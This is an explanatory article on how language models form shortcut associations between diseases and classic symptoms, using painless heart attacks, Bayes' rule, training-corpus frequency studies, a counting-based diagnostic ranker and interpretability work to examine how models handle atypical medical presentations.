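# Shortcut associations in language models answering medical questions

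## What is a shortcut association, and when does it fail?

A shortcut association is a learned link between two medical concepts, usually a disease and its best-known symptom. It gives the right answer in most cases, but a language model uses it even when the details of the case count against it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn these links by training to predict the next word in very large collections of text, where "heart attack" and "chest pain" often appear together. A model with a strong link between the two will correctly name chest pain as the main symptom of a heart attack, but it may do worse with a patient who has a heart attack without chest pain.

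A 74-year-old woman with diabetes comes to an emergency department short of breath, sweating and nauseated, but with no chest pain. She is having a heart attack (myocardial infarction, the death of heart muscle that has lost its blood supply). A doctor or model that relies on the link between heart attacks and chest pain will put lung or stomach problems first.

### Heart attacks without chest pain

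Estimates of how common cases like hers are vary. The best-known figure comes from *Prevalence, clinical characteristics, and mortality among patients with myocardial infarction* (Canto, Shlipak and colleagues, 2000), which covers 434,877 confirmed heart attacks at 1,674 American hospitals. In 142,445 of them, or 33%, the patient arrived without chest pain. These patients had waited longer before coming in (7.9 hours on average, against 5.3), and only 22.2% had a confirmed diagnosis at admission, against 50.3% of those with pain. In hospital, 23.3% died, against 9.3%. They were also older and sicker, but after adjustment their odds of dying were still about 2.2 times as high.

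In 2012 Canto, Rogers and colleagues studied 1.14 million patients from the same national registry and found that 42.0% of the women and 30.7% of the men had no chest pain (*Association of age and sex with myocardial infarction symptom presentation*). Some cardiologists thought these figures were too high. *Reality Check* (2012), a post on the *New England Journal of Medicine* blog NEJM CardioExchange, compared them with those from GRACE, an international registry in which 92% of women and 94% of men had chest pain. The post also criticized the American paper for not reporting which symptoms the patients without chest pain did have.

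Newer figures are mostly lower. *Frequencies and Trends of Myocardial Infarction Symptoms From the Years 1985-2019* (Wolfermann, Schmitz and colleagues, 2025) reports typical chest pain in 80.0% of patients in the Augsburg region of Germany between 2006 and 2019, leaving about a fifth without it. The study included only patients under 75, which excludes the group most likely to lack pain. On the other hand, it used a strict definition of typical chest pain, requiring pain or pressure behind the breastbone for more than 20 minutes. *Absence of chest discomfort in type 1 NSTEMI patients* (Altstidl, Günes-Altan and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same share without chest discomfort, 19%, among 888 patients at one German centre who had a kind of heart attack that often leaves no clear trace on an electrocardiogram (ECG).

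*Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction* (de Barros e Silva, Soeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest recent count, from Brazil. Only 4.8% of its 3,501 patients had neither chest pain nor upper abdominal pain, and roughly 10% had no chest pain. Cardiologists recorded neither kind of pain in 11.0% of their patients, compared with 3.2% for emergency physicians, but the two groups worked in different years and the cardiologists recorded symptoms as they went. Across studies, the share without chest pain runs from about a tenth to a third or more, and a fifth looks like a fair guess for a present-day European hospital.

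### Three quantities, two directions

All of these registries measure the probability of a symptom given a disease: of the people having a heart attack, how many have chest pain? A doctor at the bedside needs something else, the probability of a disease given the findings. Of the people who come in breathless and sweating with no chest pain, how many are having a heart attack? A registry of heart attack patients cannot answer that, because it leaves out everyone who turned out to have something else. (De Barros e Silva and colleagues name this among the limits of their own data.)

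Corpus frequency is how often a term, or two terms together, appear in a model's training text, whereas the other two quantities count patients. The abstract of the 2000 paper by Canto and colleagues, which is about heart attacks without chest pain, mentions chest pain a dozen times, mostly to report that patients did not have it. A program that counts which terms occur near each other would still record a dozen more pairings of heart attacks with chest pain. Textbooks also raise the counts for classic symptoms, because they explain the classic picture of a disease at length whether it fits 95% of patients or 60%. Researchers can measure how far such counts differ from the frequencies seen in patients by searching the training text.

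Shortcut associations suit questions that go from disease to symptom, but not those that go from symptoms to disease. The answer to "What is the most typical symptom of a heart attack?" is the symptom most strongly associated with heart attacks, and it doesn't depend on a particular patient. Answering "What is wrong with this woman?" requires a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the diseases that could explain her findings. One then has to compare how common each disease is and how well it accounts for the findings she has and lacks. A strong link between one disease and one symptom provides only a small part of the information needed for that comparison.

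### Bayes' rule and the missing symptom

The rule that connects the two directions is Bayes' rule. For a disease D and a finding F:

P(D given F) = P(F given D) × P(D) / [P(F given D) × P(D) + P(F given not D) × P(not D)]

P(D) is the base rate, which is how common the disease is among patients like this one before considering this patient's findings. The registries measure P(F given D). People easily forget P(F given not D), which is how often the same finding occurs in patients who have something else.

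The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 5% of patients with a certain mix of complaints are having a heart attack. Suppose also that chest pain is absent in 33% of heart attacks, as in the American registry, and in 80% of the alternatives. The probability of a heart attack in a patient without chest pain is then

0.33 × 0.05 / (0.33 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.0165 / 0.7765, or about 2%.

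The same sum is easier to see as a crowd of 10,000 such patients:

| | Chest pain | No chest pain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 335 | 165 | 500 |
| Something else | 1,900 | 7,600 | 9,500 |
| All | 2,235 | 7,765 | 10,000 |

The missing symptom lowers the probability from 5% to about 2%. Whether 2% justifies a test depends on how burdensome the test is and how much harm a missed diagnosis could do. Here, an ECG is quick and harmless, while an untreated heart attack can kill. De Barros e Silva and colleagues advise an ECG for patients, especially elderly ones, who have unexplained malaise, sweating, vomiting or breathlessness, even though painless heart attacks were rare in their data.

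In the left-hand column of the table, chest pain accompanies 67% of these heart attacks, but only 335 of the 2,235 patients with chest pain, or 15%, are having one. Someone who takes 67% as the chance that a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack overestimates it by a factor of more than four.

The base rate affects the result more than the disputed share of heart attacks that are painless. Using the Augsburg figure of 20% in place of 33% lowers the painless patient's probability to about 1.3%, so the long-disputed difference between the registries changes the result by less than one percentage point. But if she belongs to a group in which 20% are having a heart attack, perhaps because of her age, diabetes and breathlessness, her probability is still about 9% without pain. A discriminative finding, one that separates two diagnoses which otherwise look alike, can also outweigh the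 absence of pain. If the base rate is 5% and her ECG shows a change that is twenty times as common in heart attacks as in the alternatives, with or without pain, her probability rises from 2% to about 30%. The shortcut fails in this case because it dismisses a heart attack for lack of chest pain despite the ECG.

### Atypical presentations and human error

Clinicians call a case like hers an atypical presentation. The most common definition is "a shortage of prototypical features", which *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine* (Harada, Kawamura and colleagues, 2025) traces to an earlier review of errors in primary care. Prototypical features may be those doctors see most often in patients with the disease, those that appear when the disease is advanced, or those that textbooks list.

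These criteria can disagree. Wolfermann and colleagues class pain in the left arm as a typical symptom of a heart attack and shortness of breath as an atypical one, but in the most recent period they studied, shortness of breath was slightly more common (48.4% of patients, compared with 44.9% for arm pain). This matters for language models because they are trained on textbooks and a great deal of other writing, not on direct observation of patients.

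Harada and colleagues also classify a disease's features more finely. Primary features are the classic ones, such as chest pain in a heart attack. Suggestive features are not classic but would still make a doctor think of the disease, such as shock with fluid on the lungs in a heart attack. Uncommon features belong to the disease but rarely occur. Chameleon features are classic signs of some other disease, like the sudden confusion that can be the first sign of a stroke. Chameleon features should be the hardest for anyone reasoning by association, because they weaken the link to the right diagnosis and also strengthen the link to a wrong one. The clinical evidence on this is limited, however, since only one of the definitions that Harada and colleagues sorted fit the chameleon pattern.

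Human doctors miss atypical cases more often than typical ones. Of the 56 papers in the review by Harada and colleagues, 55 described some association between atypical presentation and diagnostic error. In 31, errors and atypical presentations occurred together; in nine, atypical cases took longer to diagnose; and in one, the presentations of misdiagnosed patients were more atypical than those of other patients. The other 14 only named atypical presentation as a contributing factor, several of them based on what doctors said in surveys or interviews. The paper that found no effect appears, from the review's table, to be a 1997 German study of 87 patients with achalasia, a swallowing disorder. Patients with and without atypical symptoms had waited about equally long for a diagnosis.

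The 55-to-1 ratio overstates the strength of the evidence. The reviewers admitted only papers that addressed the link, and researchers seldom write about a link they do not expect to find. Fewer than two thirds of the papers explained how they identified an atypical case. Hindsight may also bias the results, because someone reviewing a case who knows that the doctor got it wrong has a reason to call it atypical. The experiments avoid this hindsight problem. In one experiment with 27 participants, 35% of the physicians misdiagnosed an atypical stroke and none misdiagnosed a typical one. The study is small, but its result agrees with the large registries, and the association is probably real.

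The same habit shows up before a patient reaches a doctor. A 2022 analysis, *Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration*, covers 5,418 calls to medical services about people who were having heart attacks. Of the patients whose caller mentioned chest pain, 90% got an emergency ambulance, compared with 40% of the others. In the paper's model, sending an ambulance to everyone would not have improved survival, but giving aspirin to all the patients without chest pain who travelled by ambulance would have cut their 30-day mortality from 12.8% to 7.4%.

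### Shortcut learning and the Einstellung effect

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. One of its examples is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails on cows at the beach, because much of what it had learned to detect was grass. In another example, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, in some cases by a metal token visible in the picture, and combined that with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

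Chest pain is a better clue than grass or a metal token because a heart attack causes it. A closer parallel is the way standard image networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture is a real attribute of an animal, but the networks treat it as the whole definition. A model that equates heart attacks with chest pain makes the same kind of mistake.

While shortcut learning describes how a system acquires a rule, the Einstellung effect, a term from psychology, describes how people persist with a familiar solution when a problem calls for another one. The classic demonstration is Abraham Luchins's work with water-jar puzzles in the 1940s. People who had solved a series of puzzles with one method kept using it on later puzzles that had a much simpler solution, which people without the practice usually found. The practiced group could have solved these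 puzzles the simpler way but did not look for it. Similarly, a language model may correctly state that heart attacks can be painless when asked directly, yet still answer a case from the usual association between heart attacks and chest pain, so a wrong answer does not by itself show that the model lacks the knowledge.

A shortcut can give the right answer. In the illustrative table, the rule "no chest pain, so no heart attack" is right for 7,600 of the 7,765 patients without pain, or 98%, but it misses 165 of the 500 heart attacks. Reporting only the 98% makes the rule look excellent. The rule also misses some groups more often than others. Altstidl and colleagues found that women and people with diabetes, anaemia or an irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation) were more likely to have no chest discomfort. Patients without chest discomfort also died, went into shock or needed mechanical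 ventilation in hospital nearly three times as often as the rest.

Sound reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer, which complicates any test of a model. A doctor who knows only that a patient has no pain reasons well in ranking a heart attack low, but will sometimes be wrong. To count such an answer as a failure, the tester has to include details that favour a heart attack.

### Vignettes and MedQA

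Researchers usually supply a patient's details in a vignette, a short written case that serves as a test question. *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) used 25 vignettes drawn from real patients. Each gave the patient's age, sex, main complaint, medical history, medication and examination findings. The researchers asked ChatGPT to list possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Other vignettes end in a multiple-choice question with one correct answer.

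The best-known collection of that second sort is MedQA. According to Qin, Liu and Nguyen's *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration* (2024), its questions come from professional board exams and follow the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which American doctors must pass to practise. Models now answer nearly all questions of this kind correctly. In Qin and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 53.6% of the MedQA questions correctly and GPT-4-turbo 83.2% when reasoning step by step. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got only 40 of 1,273 medical exam questions wrong, a score of 96.86%.

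Scores like these show that the models hold a great deal of medical knowledge, but they are poor evidence about whether the models use shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues point out that when test questions resemble the training material, a shortcut and the intended solution both score well, so the score doesn't show which one a model used. They compare this to a student who learns a chapter by rote and beats a classmate who understood it, because the multiple-choice exam rewards recall. An exam writer who wants a fair question about heart attacks has good reason to give the patient chest pain, and a model can then answer correctly either by weighing the whole case or by matching "chest pain" to "heart attack".

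## Where do the associations come from?

In next-word training, a language model receives some text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the word that followed in the text. The usual penalty for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word.

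Over a whole corpus, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 80 of every 100 sentences beginning "The main symptom of a heart attack is" continue with "chest pain", the best prediction for that continuation is 80%, regardless of how many real patients have chest pain. The penalty is the same whether thousands of clinicians reported the pairing independently or thousands of web pages copied it from one textbook.

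Vignettes are harder to predict because hardly any patient history of that length occurs twice in the training text. The model has to build its answer from what it has learned about the parts, such as the patient's age, complaint and test results. It can draw on many links between pairs of concepts, since almost every passage about a disease contains a few. But training rewards anything that improves prediction, including weighing several findings together, so we can't infer from the training method alone how heavily a model relies on pairs.

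### Repetition and the form of a stored fact

Repeated pairing leaves a measurable trace inside a model. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts such as which instrument a musician plays or which city is a country's largest. A model represents "Miles Davis" internally as a long list of numbers, s, and its coming answer, "trumpet", as another list, o. For some relations, one simple formula leads from the first to the second:

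o ≈ W s + b

The same table of numbers W and the same offset b then work for nearly every musician. Researchers call this a linear representation. To test it, Merullo and colleagues used the formula to edit the representation of Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar", and measured how often such edits worked.

The success rate of the edits rose with the number of times the two halves of a fact appeared together in the training text (a correlation of 0.82). How often either half appeared alone predicted success less well (0.66 and 0.59). In OLMo 7B, a model with about 7 billion weights and published training text, edits worked almost every time once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for another model, GPT-J, and about 4,000 for a smaller OLMo. It made no difference whether a model reached that number early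 or late in training.

These facts are not medical, and most have a single right answer, whereas breathlessness is a symptom of dozens of diseases. The evidence is also correlational. A model can also recall a fact without storing it in this form. OLMo 7B matched stars to their constellations with 84% accuracy, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. Those pairs co-occurred only about 21 times on average, so repetition seems to make a link simple and uniform, but a model can learn a fact from much less repetition.

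### Medical text online and in hospitals

If a model's associations follow its training text, the kind of text matters. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) examined this using medical abbreviations, which are easier to search for than symptoms. They counted documents in which an abbreviation appeared with its full meaning, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o check samples because "CA", for example, can mean cancer or California. The models they tested were generally more accurate on abbreviations with higher counts (rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.72). Without this check, the correlations were weaker (0.44 to 0.66).

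They then took 100 abbreviations from the discharge notes of one American hospital and compared how often each appeared in the notes and in Dolma, the text used to train OLMo. The correlation was only 0.15, too weak to distinguish from zero with 100 items. Some of the gaps are enormous:

| Abbreviation | Meaning | Dolma (estimated documents) | Hospital notes (occurrences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
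| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 875 | 179,351 |
| AFIB | atrial fibrillation | 111,475 | 82,950 |
| GBM | glioblastoma | 204,479 | 1,824 |

Glioblastoma, a brain cancer, appears often in research papers but rarely in hospital records. Doctors constantly record normal findings, using abbreviations such as AVSS and EOMI. Every model in the comparison failed the question on AVSS except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger commercial model whose training text is not public.

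The table doesn't prove that the ideas behind AVSS and EOMI are missing online, because an abbreviation can be rare there if people writing for the public spell it out. It does show that published text can be a poor guide to what clinicians write down. Results from a model called MeLLaMA provide some evidence that models lack this knowledge because the text is missing from their training data. Its developers continued training Meta's LLaMA 2 13B on medical text that included notes from the same hospital collection. MeLLaMA got 84% of the 100 abbreviations right, compared with 61% for the original model. The test favors MeLLaMA, though, because the questions came from the same collection of notes.

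The medical text in training data probably favours classic symptoms, much as textbooks do, because most of it explains or investigates diseases and does not record ordinary patients one after another. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal sorted the Dolma documents containing each medical abbreviation they studied and found that research publications were the largest source. These supplied a median of 46% of documents for one set of abbreviations and 33% for the hospital set, while patient forums and clinician forums supplied 1% or 2% each. Case reports add atypical presentations, because journals publish them when a patient is unusual, but their introductions usually repeat the classic picture too. Direct counts of typical and atypical presentations in a training corpus would be better evidence than this inference from abbreviations.

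Models also pick up some of what a text claims about two terms, beyond the fact that they occur together. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal tested 12 disputed health claims, such as that magnets treat arthritis. For two models with known training text, the tendency to repeat a claim followed the share of documents supporting it more closely than the number of supporting documents. This suggests, though from only 12 claims, that a paper about heart attacks without chest pain may strengthen the link between the two less than a count of its words would imply. Four general models denied the claims in 85% of answers when asked whether there was any evidence for them, but when asked how the supposed effects worked, they denied the claims in only 54% of answers and supported them in 31%. Models can therefore repeat a link that they reject when asked directly, as in the Einstellung effect.

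### Disease counts and real prevalence

In an earlier study, *Cross-Care* (2024), Chen, Gallifant and colleagues compared who gets a disease according to text, models and patient data. They searched the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text, for mentions of 89 diseases near terms for gender, race or ethnicity. They then measured the probability that various models assigned to sentences of the form "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America". This gave them two rankings of groups for each disease, one from the text and one from the model. For 15 diseases, American health surveys supplied a third ranking, based on real prevalence.

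The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, −1 when the order is reversed and around 0 when they are unrelated. For models trained only on the Pile, agreement with real prevalence was near zero. Newer models of the time, including Llama 3 and Mistral, did no better, with values from −0.73 to 0.33 and a median of −0.05.

Agreement with the text was usually higher, especially for gender, but still not high. For race and ethnicity, a model's top-ranked group was often not the one with the highest count in the text. In the Pile, Indigenous people ranked second from last for 86 of the 89 diseases, whereas the models put Hispanic people in that position for nearly all of them. For gender, larger models matched the text less closely than smaller ones.

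The counts are rough. White people ranked first for 87 of the 89 diseases, but the search did not distinguish "white" as a description of people from "white blood cells". The comparison to prevalence is also flawed, because the surveys give the rate of a disease within each group, while the test sentence concerns which group most patients belong to. A disease can be most common among Indigenous Americans while most of its patients are White, because there are far more White Americans. A model that correctly ranked White people first for the test sentence would then disagree with the survey ranking. This problem barely affects the gender comparison, since there are about as many men as women, and the correlation with prevalence was near zero there too. *Cross-Care* therefore provides fair evidence that these models reflected prevalence poorly, but weaker evidence that they had copied the counts.

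Changing the training text tests the source of the associations more directly than comparing rankings does. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) describes models trained on a new 89-billion-token collection of healthcare text (a token is a word or piece of a word) and others trained on general web text. In a test of opioid prescribing, the healthcare-trained models overprescribed for two ethnic groups and underprescribed for elderly patients. The web-trained models showed a different pattern. The choice of training text evidently matters, though its effects were often unpredictable.

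### Diagnosis by counting

In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Pu and colleagues (2025) built the Frequency-Based Probabilistic Ranker to test how well a system could answer exam questions using only co-occurrence counts. They ran it on 719 MedQA questions that ask for the most likely diagnosis and offer five options.

The ranker works in three steps. First, GPT-4o reads the vignette, without the final question or the answer options, and lists five clinical concepts of at most four words each. It also marks whether the patient has each one. Second, a search tool counts how often each candidate diagnosis appears in a model's training text, and how often it appears within 1,000 tokens of each concept. Third, a formula turns the counts into a score for each diagnosis, and the ranker picks the one with the highest score as its answer.

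The formula is Bayes' rule with a simplifying assumption, known as Naive Bayes: once the diagnosis is fixed, each finding is independent of the others. For a diagnosis d and findings x₁ to xₖ,

P(d given x₁, …, xₖ) is proportional to P(d) × P(x₁ given d) × … × P(xₖ given d)

Text counts then replace the patients. If C(d) is the number of mentions of the diagnosis, C(d, xᵢ) the number of times it appears near finding xᵢ, and N the size of the corpus, the ranker uses

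P(d) ≈ C(d) / N and P(xᵢ given d) ≈ C(d, xᵢ) / C(d)

So corpus frequency takes the place of both the base rate and the typicality of a symptom. N is the same for every option and drops out. Multiplying the remaining terms leaves C(d) once on top and k times underneath, and taking logarithms gives the score:

S(d) = Σ log(C(d, xᵢ) + δ) − (k − 1) × log(C(d) + δ)

The small number δ prevents the logarithm of zero when a pair never occurs. The published scores imply a value of 0.001.

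One of the questions describes a 35-year-old woman with double vision, difficulty climbing stairs and weakness when brushing her hair. Her right eyelid droops, and droops further when she looks up at the ceiling for two minutes. Her symptoms get worse with exercise and disappear after a few hours of rest. The answer is myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. These are the counts from RedPajama, a public corpus of web pages, books and papers:

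| Diagnosis | All mentions | Near "muscle weakness" | Near "double vision" | Near "drooping eyelid" | Near "difficulty climbing stairs" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myasthenia gravis | 172,022 | 49,850 | 5,363 | 347 | 66 | −25.69 |
| Polymyositis | 58,044 | 13,024 | 225 | 3 | 103 | −30.16 |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | 88,262 | 11,205 | 815 | 14 | 26 | −30.54 |
| Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis | 337,568 | 16,886 | 654 | 16 | 49 | −34.94 |
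| Multiple sclerosis | about 1,500,000 | 27,264 | 10,611 | 63 | 45 | −36.36 |

The fifth concept, "diminished motor strength", never appears near any of the five diagnoses, so it lowers every score equally.

Multiple sclerosis appears near "double vision" about twice as often as myasthenia gravis does, but people write about multiple sclerosis nearly nine times as much. Double vision therefore appears near only 0.7% of mentions of multiple sclerosis, compared with 3.1% of mentions of myasthenia gravis. For a drooping eyelid, the share is almost 50 times as high for myasthenia gravis. Polymyositis, an inflammation of the muscles, scores higher for climbing stairs, but not by enough to offset its lower scores for the eye symptoms. The top two scores differ by about 4.5, so the formula gives myasthenia gravis nearly 90 times the probability of polymyositis.

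The ranker got this right even though the five concepts leave out the hallmark of myasthenia gravis, weakness that worsens with use and improves with rest. If an examiner rewrote the case so that rest made no difference, the concepts and the score could stay the same.

In another question, about a five-year-old girl with early pubic and underarm hair, an ovarian mass and high estrogen, the ranker gave the wrong diagnosis. The mass and the hormone level point to a granulosa cell tumour, which grows in the ovary and produces estrogen. The ranker put it third and chose congenital adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited hormone disorder. Three of the ranker's five concepts were about body hair, and it counted them as three separate pieces of evidence because it assumes that concepts are independent. That probably favoured the wrong diagnosis, but confirming it would require the individual counts.

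### Similar scores, different questions

Counting in Dolma gave the right diagnosis for 46.7% of the 719 questions, while OLMo 7B, trained on Dolma, got 44.1% right. Counting in RedPajama got 44.5% right, while LLaMA 65B, trained on RedPajama, got 47.0%. Neither difference between counting and the model is statistically significant (p = 0.30 and 0.33). Random guessing would get 20% right.

GPT-4o is a much stronger model than either of these, but the ranker's score does not seem to depend entirely on GPT-4o's choice of informative concepts. The Dolma ranker still scored 44.0% when Jia, Pu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a weaker model, Qwen2.5-32B. On 639 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the ranker scored 52.7% and OLMo 54.9%. The ranker did somewhat better on questions from the basic-science part of the American exam (51.2%) than on those from the clinical parts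 (44.3%).

The models don't seem to have reached their answers by counting, as the ranker does. If OLMo had, it should have gotten mostly the same questions right as the ranker, but both were right on only 24.8% of questions. The ranker alone was right on 21.9%, OLMo alone on 19.3%, and neither on about a third. Two unrelated methods with these accuracies would both be right on about 20.6%, and the slight excess over chance may only mean that some questions are easy for any method. The overlap for LLaMA was just as small.

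Because the two methods fail on different questions, combining them can help. Jia, Pu and colleagues kept the model's answer if it was among the ranker's top three and otherwise took the ranker's first choice. This raised accuracy from 47.0% to 50.8% for LLaMA and from 44.1% to 47.3% for OLMo, though OLMo's gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

The weak overlap rules out a model that only adds up exact phrases. It is weaker evidence against subtler associations, because the ranker counts only exact matches. In one question, "throbbing headache" never appeared near the correct answer, "hypertensive emergency". Adding synonyms such as "pounding headache" moved that answer from fourth place to first. A language model learns that such phrases are related, so it could depend heavily on associations and still disagree with the ranker.

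Word-level effects persist in models, however. Bitterman (2025), a co-author of *Cross-Care*, describes tests in which most models matched brand names of drugs to their generic names very well, yet answered medical questions differently when one name replaced the other. Performance dropped even when the researchers supplied the matching names with the question. Bitterman also warns that common training corpora contain many MedQA questions, which would let a model recall an answer instead of working it out. Jia, Pu and colleagues state that their 719 questions were not in Dolma or RedPajama.

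The ranker also ignores findings that a patient lacks. This had little effect here, because only 16 of the 719 questions had a negated concept among the five. For a heart attack without chest pain, the ranker would ignore the absence of chest pain and score only the other findings.

Both language models in the comparison are weak by current standards. OLMo 7B is small, and LLaMA 65B dates from 2023. Recent models answer nearly all such exam questions correctly, so a method that gets fewer than half right cannot explain their performance.

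### Tracing a diagnosis inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model while it answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The paper uses the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which replaces part of the model with a substitute made of "features", units that are each active for a recognisable concept such as pregnancy or a drooping eyelid. The researchers then draw a graph showing which features strengthen or weaken others as the model reaches a particular answer.

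The paper's main medical prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain under the right ribs, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model was asked which one other symptom to ask her about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure.

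The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but features for it became active. Pregnancy features contributed most to activating them, followed by blood pressure features, while features for the pain, headache and liver results contributed less. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of the condition, including the two that the model suggested. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can also cause pain under the right ribs, were active at the same time.

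A graph drawn from a substitute model is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it by suppressing the preeclampsia features in Claude itself. The features for visual problems and other signs of preeclampsia weakened, and the model's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. If the model had linked the woman's findings directly to visual disturbances, suppressing the diagnosis should have made little difference. On this prompt, the unstated diagnosis was therefore an intermediate step between the findings and the question.

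A model that forms an intermediate diagnosis may still be using a shortcut. "Pregnant with high blood pressure" suggests preeclampsia, which suggests visual disturbances, and each link could be a strong association learned from text. These associations lead to a sensible question here because the case is a textbook one. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this, and call it a single, brief case study. A better test of whether the model weighs evidence would add a finding that makes preeclampsia less likely and check whether the model's preeclampsia features weaken.

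The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even in these examples, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread notes that graphs of this type leave out what determines which earlier words the model draws on, and adds a way to include it.

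The results for their other medical prompts seem less clear-cut. For a woman with a sudden severe headache, the model sensibly suggested asking about neck stiffness, a sign of bleeding around the brain. Features for meningitis were also active, although meningitis was not especially likely. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

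In another prompt, a 45-year-old man has had a month of growing fatigue and breathlessness, and his ankles swell by evening. The model suggested asking about chest pain. The swelling and breathlessness activated features for heart failure, which fits those symptoms. Features for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, also pushed the model towards "chest pain", although they received only weak input from any of his symptoms. Asking about chest pain is a good question because the answer helps to distinguish the two conditions. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model was comparing how likely chest pain is in each. A habitual link between heart trouble and chest pain would have produced the same question.

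## How well do models handle real atypical cases?

The most direct test is to give a model the histories of patients who presented atypically and count how often it names the right disease. Shikino and colleagues did this with ChatGPT in March 2024, using the 25 vignettes mentioned earlier. The cases came from a special issue of a Japanese journal for general physicians and described common diseases with atypical presentations. Each case included a wrong diagnosis doctors had made first. Two physicians sorted the cases into four grades, from nearly typical (grade 1) to markedly atypical (grade 4), and a third settled disagreements. ChatGPT received the complete cases in Japanese.

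| Grade | Cases | Right diagnosis ranked first | Right diagnosis in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 25 | 3 | 11 |

These counts follow the paper's list of individual cases. Its summary by grade gives 4 for the top five in grade 1, but the count must be 5 to reach the paper's total of 11.

ChatGPT ranked the right disease first in only 12% of cases. It missed appendicitis in a 45-year-old man and aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, in a 60-year-old man. It ranked heart attack second for a 55-year-old woman who was having one.

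The decline from grade to grade fits a model that relies on typical features, but the evidence for it is weak. ChatGPT listed the right diagnosis in its top five for 9 of the 15 less atypical cases and 2 of the 10 more atypical ones. Shikino and colleagues report this difference as just significant (p = 0.048), but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives a p-value of about 0.10. The diseases also differ from grade to grade, so the grade 4 diseases may be harder to diagnose even in typical cases. The study had no typical cases of the same diseases for comparison, and no doctors attempted the vignettes. Since doctors had already misdiagnosed every patient, the low overall score doesn't show that ChatGPT was worse than they were.

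No one seems to have published a repeat of the test with models from 2025 or 2026. The early result is still useful, but it is about a model that newer ones surpassed long ago.

### Case reports as a test

*CUPCase* (Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues, 2025) collects 3,562 case reports that a medical journal published between 2012 and 2020. GPT-4o picked the right diagnosis from four options in 87.9% of them.

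Part of the gap between 12% and 87.9% comes from the answer options. A program chose the wrong options by searching the official list of diagnosis codes for descriptions that resembled the right answer, but diseases with similar descriptions aren't necessarily ones a doctor might confuse. For Gorlin syndrome, an inherited condition that causes skin cancers, two of the three wrong options were disorders of the right eye. The questions also seem fairly easy. The weakest of the 13 models scored 77.5%, and GPT-4o got 76.8% right after reading only the first fifth of each case.

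Perets and colleagues also asked the models to name the diagnosis without options, which is closer to what a doctor does. GPT-4o again did best, with a BERTScore of 0.764. BERTScore rates how similar two texts are, with 1 as a perfect match, so it is not the share of correct answers. The wrong options in the multiple-choice version had average scores of 0.68 to 0.70 when compared with the right answers, so a model could reach 0.764 while giving many wrong diagnoses. In two earlier studies that Perets and colleagues cite, which did count correct open answers, GPT-4 put the right diagnosis first in 39% of 70 complex cases and in 42% of 75.

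Models may also have seen some of the reports during training, since all of them had been published years before. Perets and colleagues used a smaller model to delete mentions of the diagnosis from the case texts, but 5 of the 35 cases checked afterward still contained it. After a second round of deletion, another 35 cases had no mentions of the diagnosis, though a sample of that size can't rule out leaks in several percent of the collection.

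The main difficulty in using *CUPCase* to study shortcuts is that it mixes rare diseases, uncommon presentations of common diseases and unexpected responses to treatment, and its headline scores do not separate them.

### Rare diseases and atypical presentations

A rare disease can present exactly as textbooks describe it, but its low base rate counts against the correct diagnosis, so the findings have to be strong enough to outweigh it. When a common disease presents atypically, the base rate favours the correct diagnosis, but most of the findings that would normally support it are missing.

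A shortcut association can even help with a rare disease. Relapsing polychondritis, for example, is an autoimmune disease that attacks cartilage in places such as the ears, nose and airways. A model that strongly associates inflamed ear cartilage with this disease will get the textbook case right using little other information. The same model could still miss a heart attack that occurs without chest pain.

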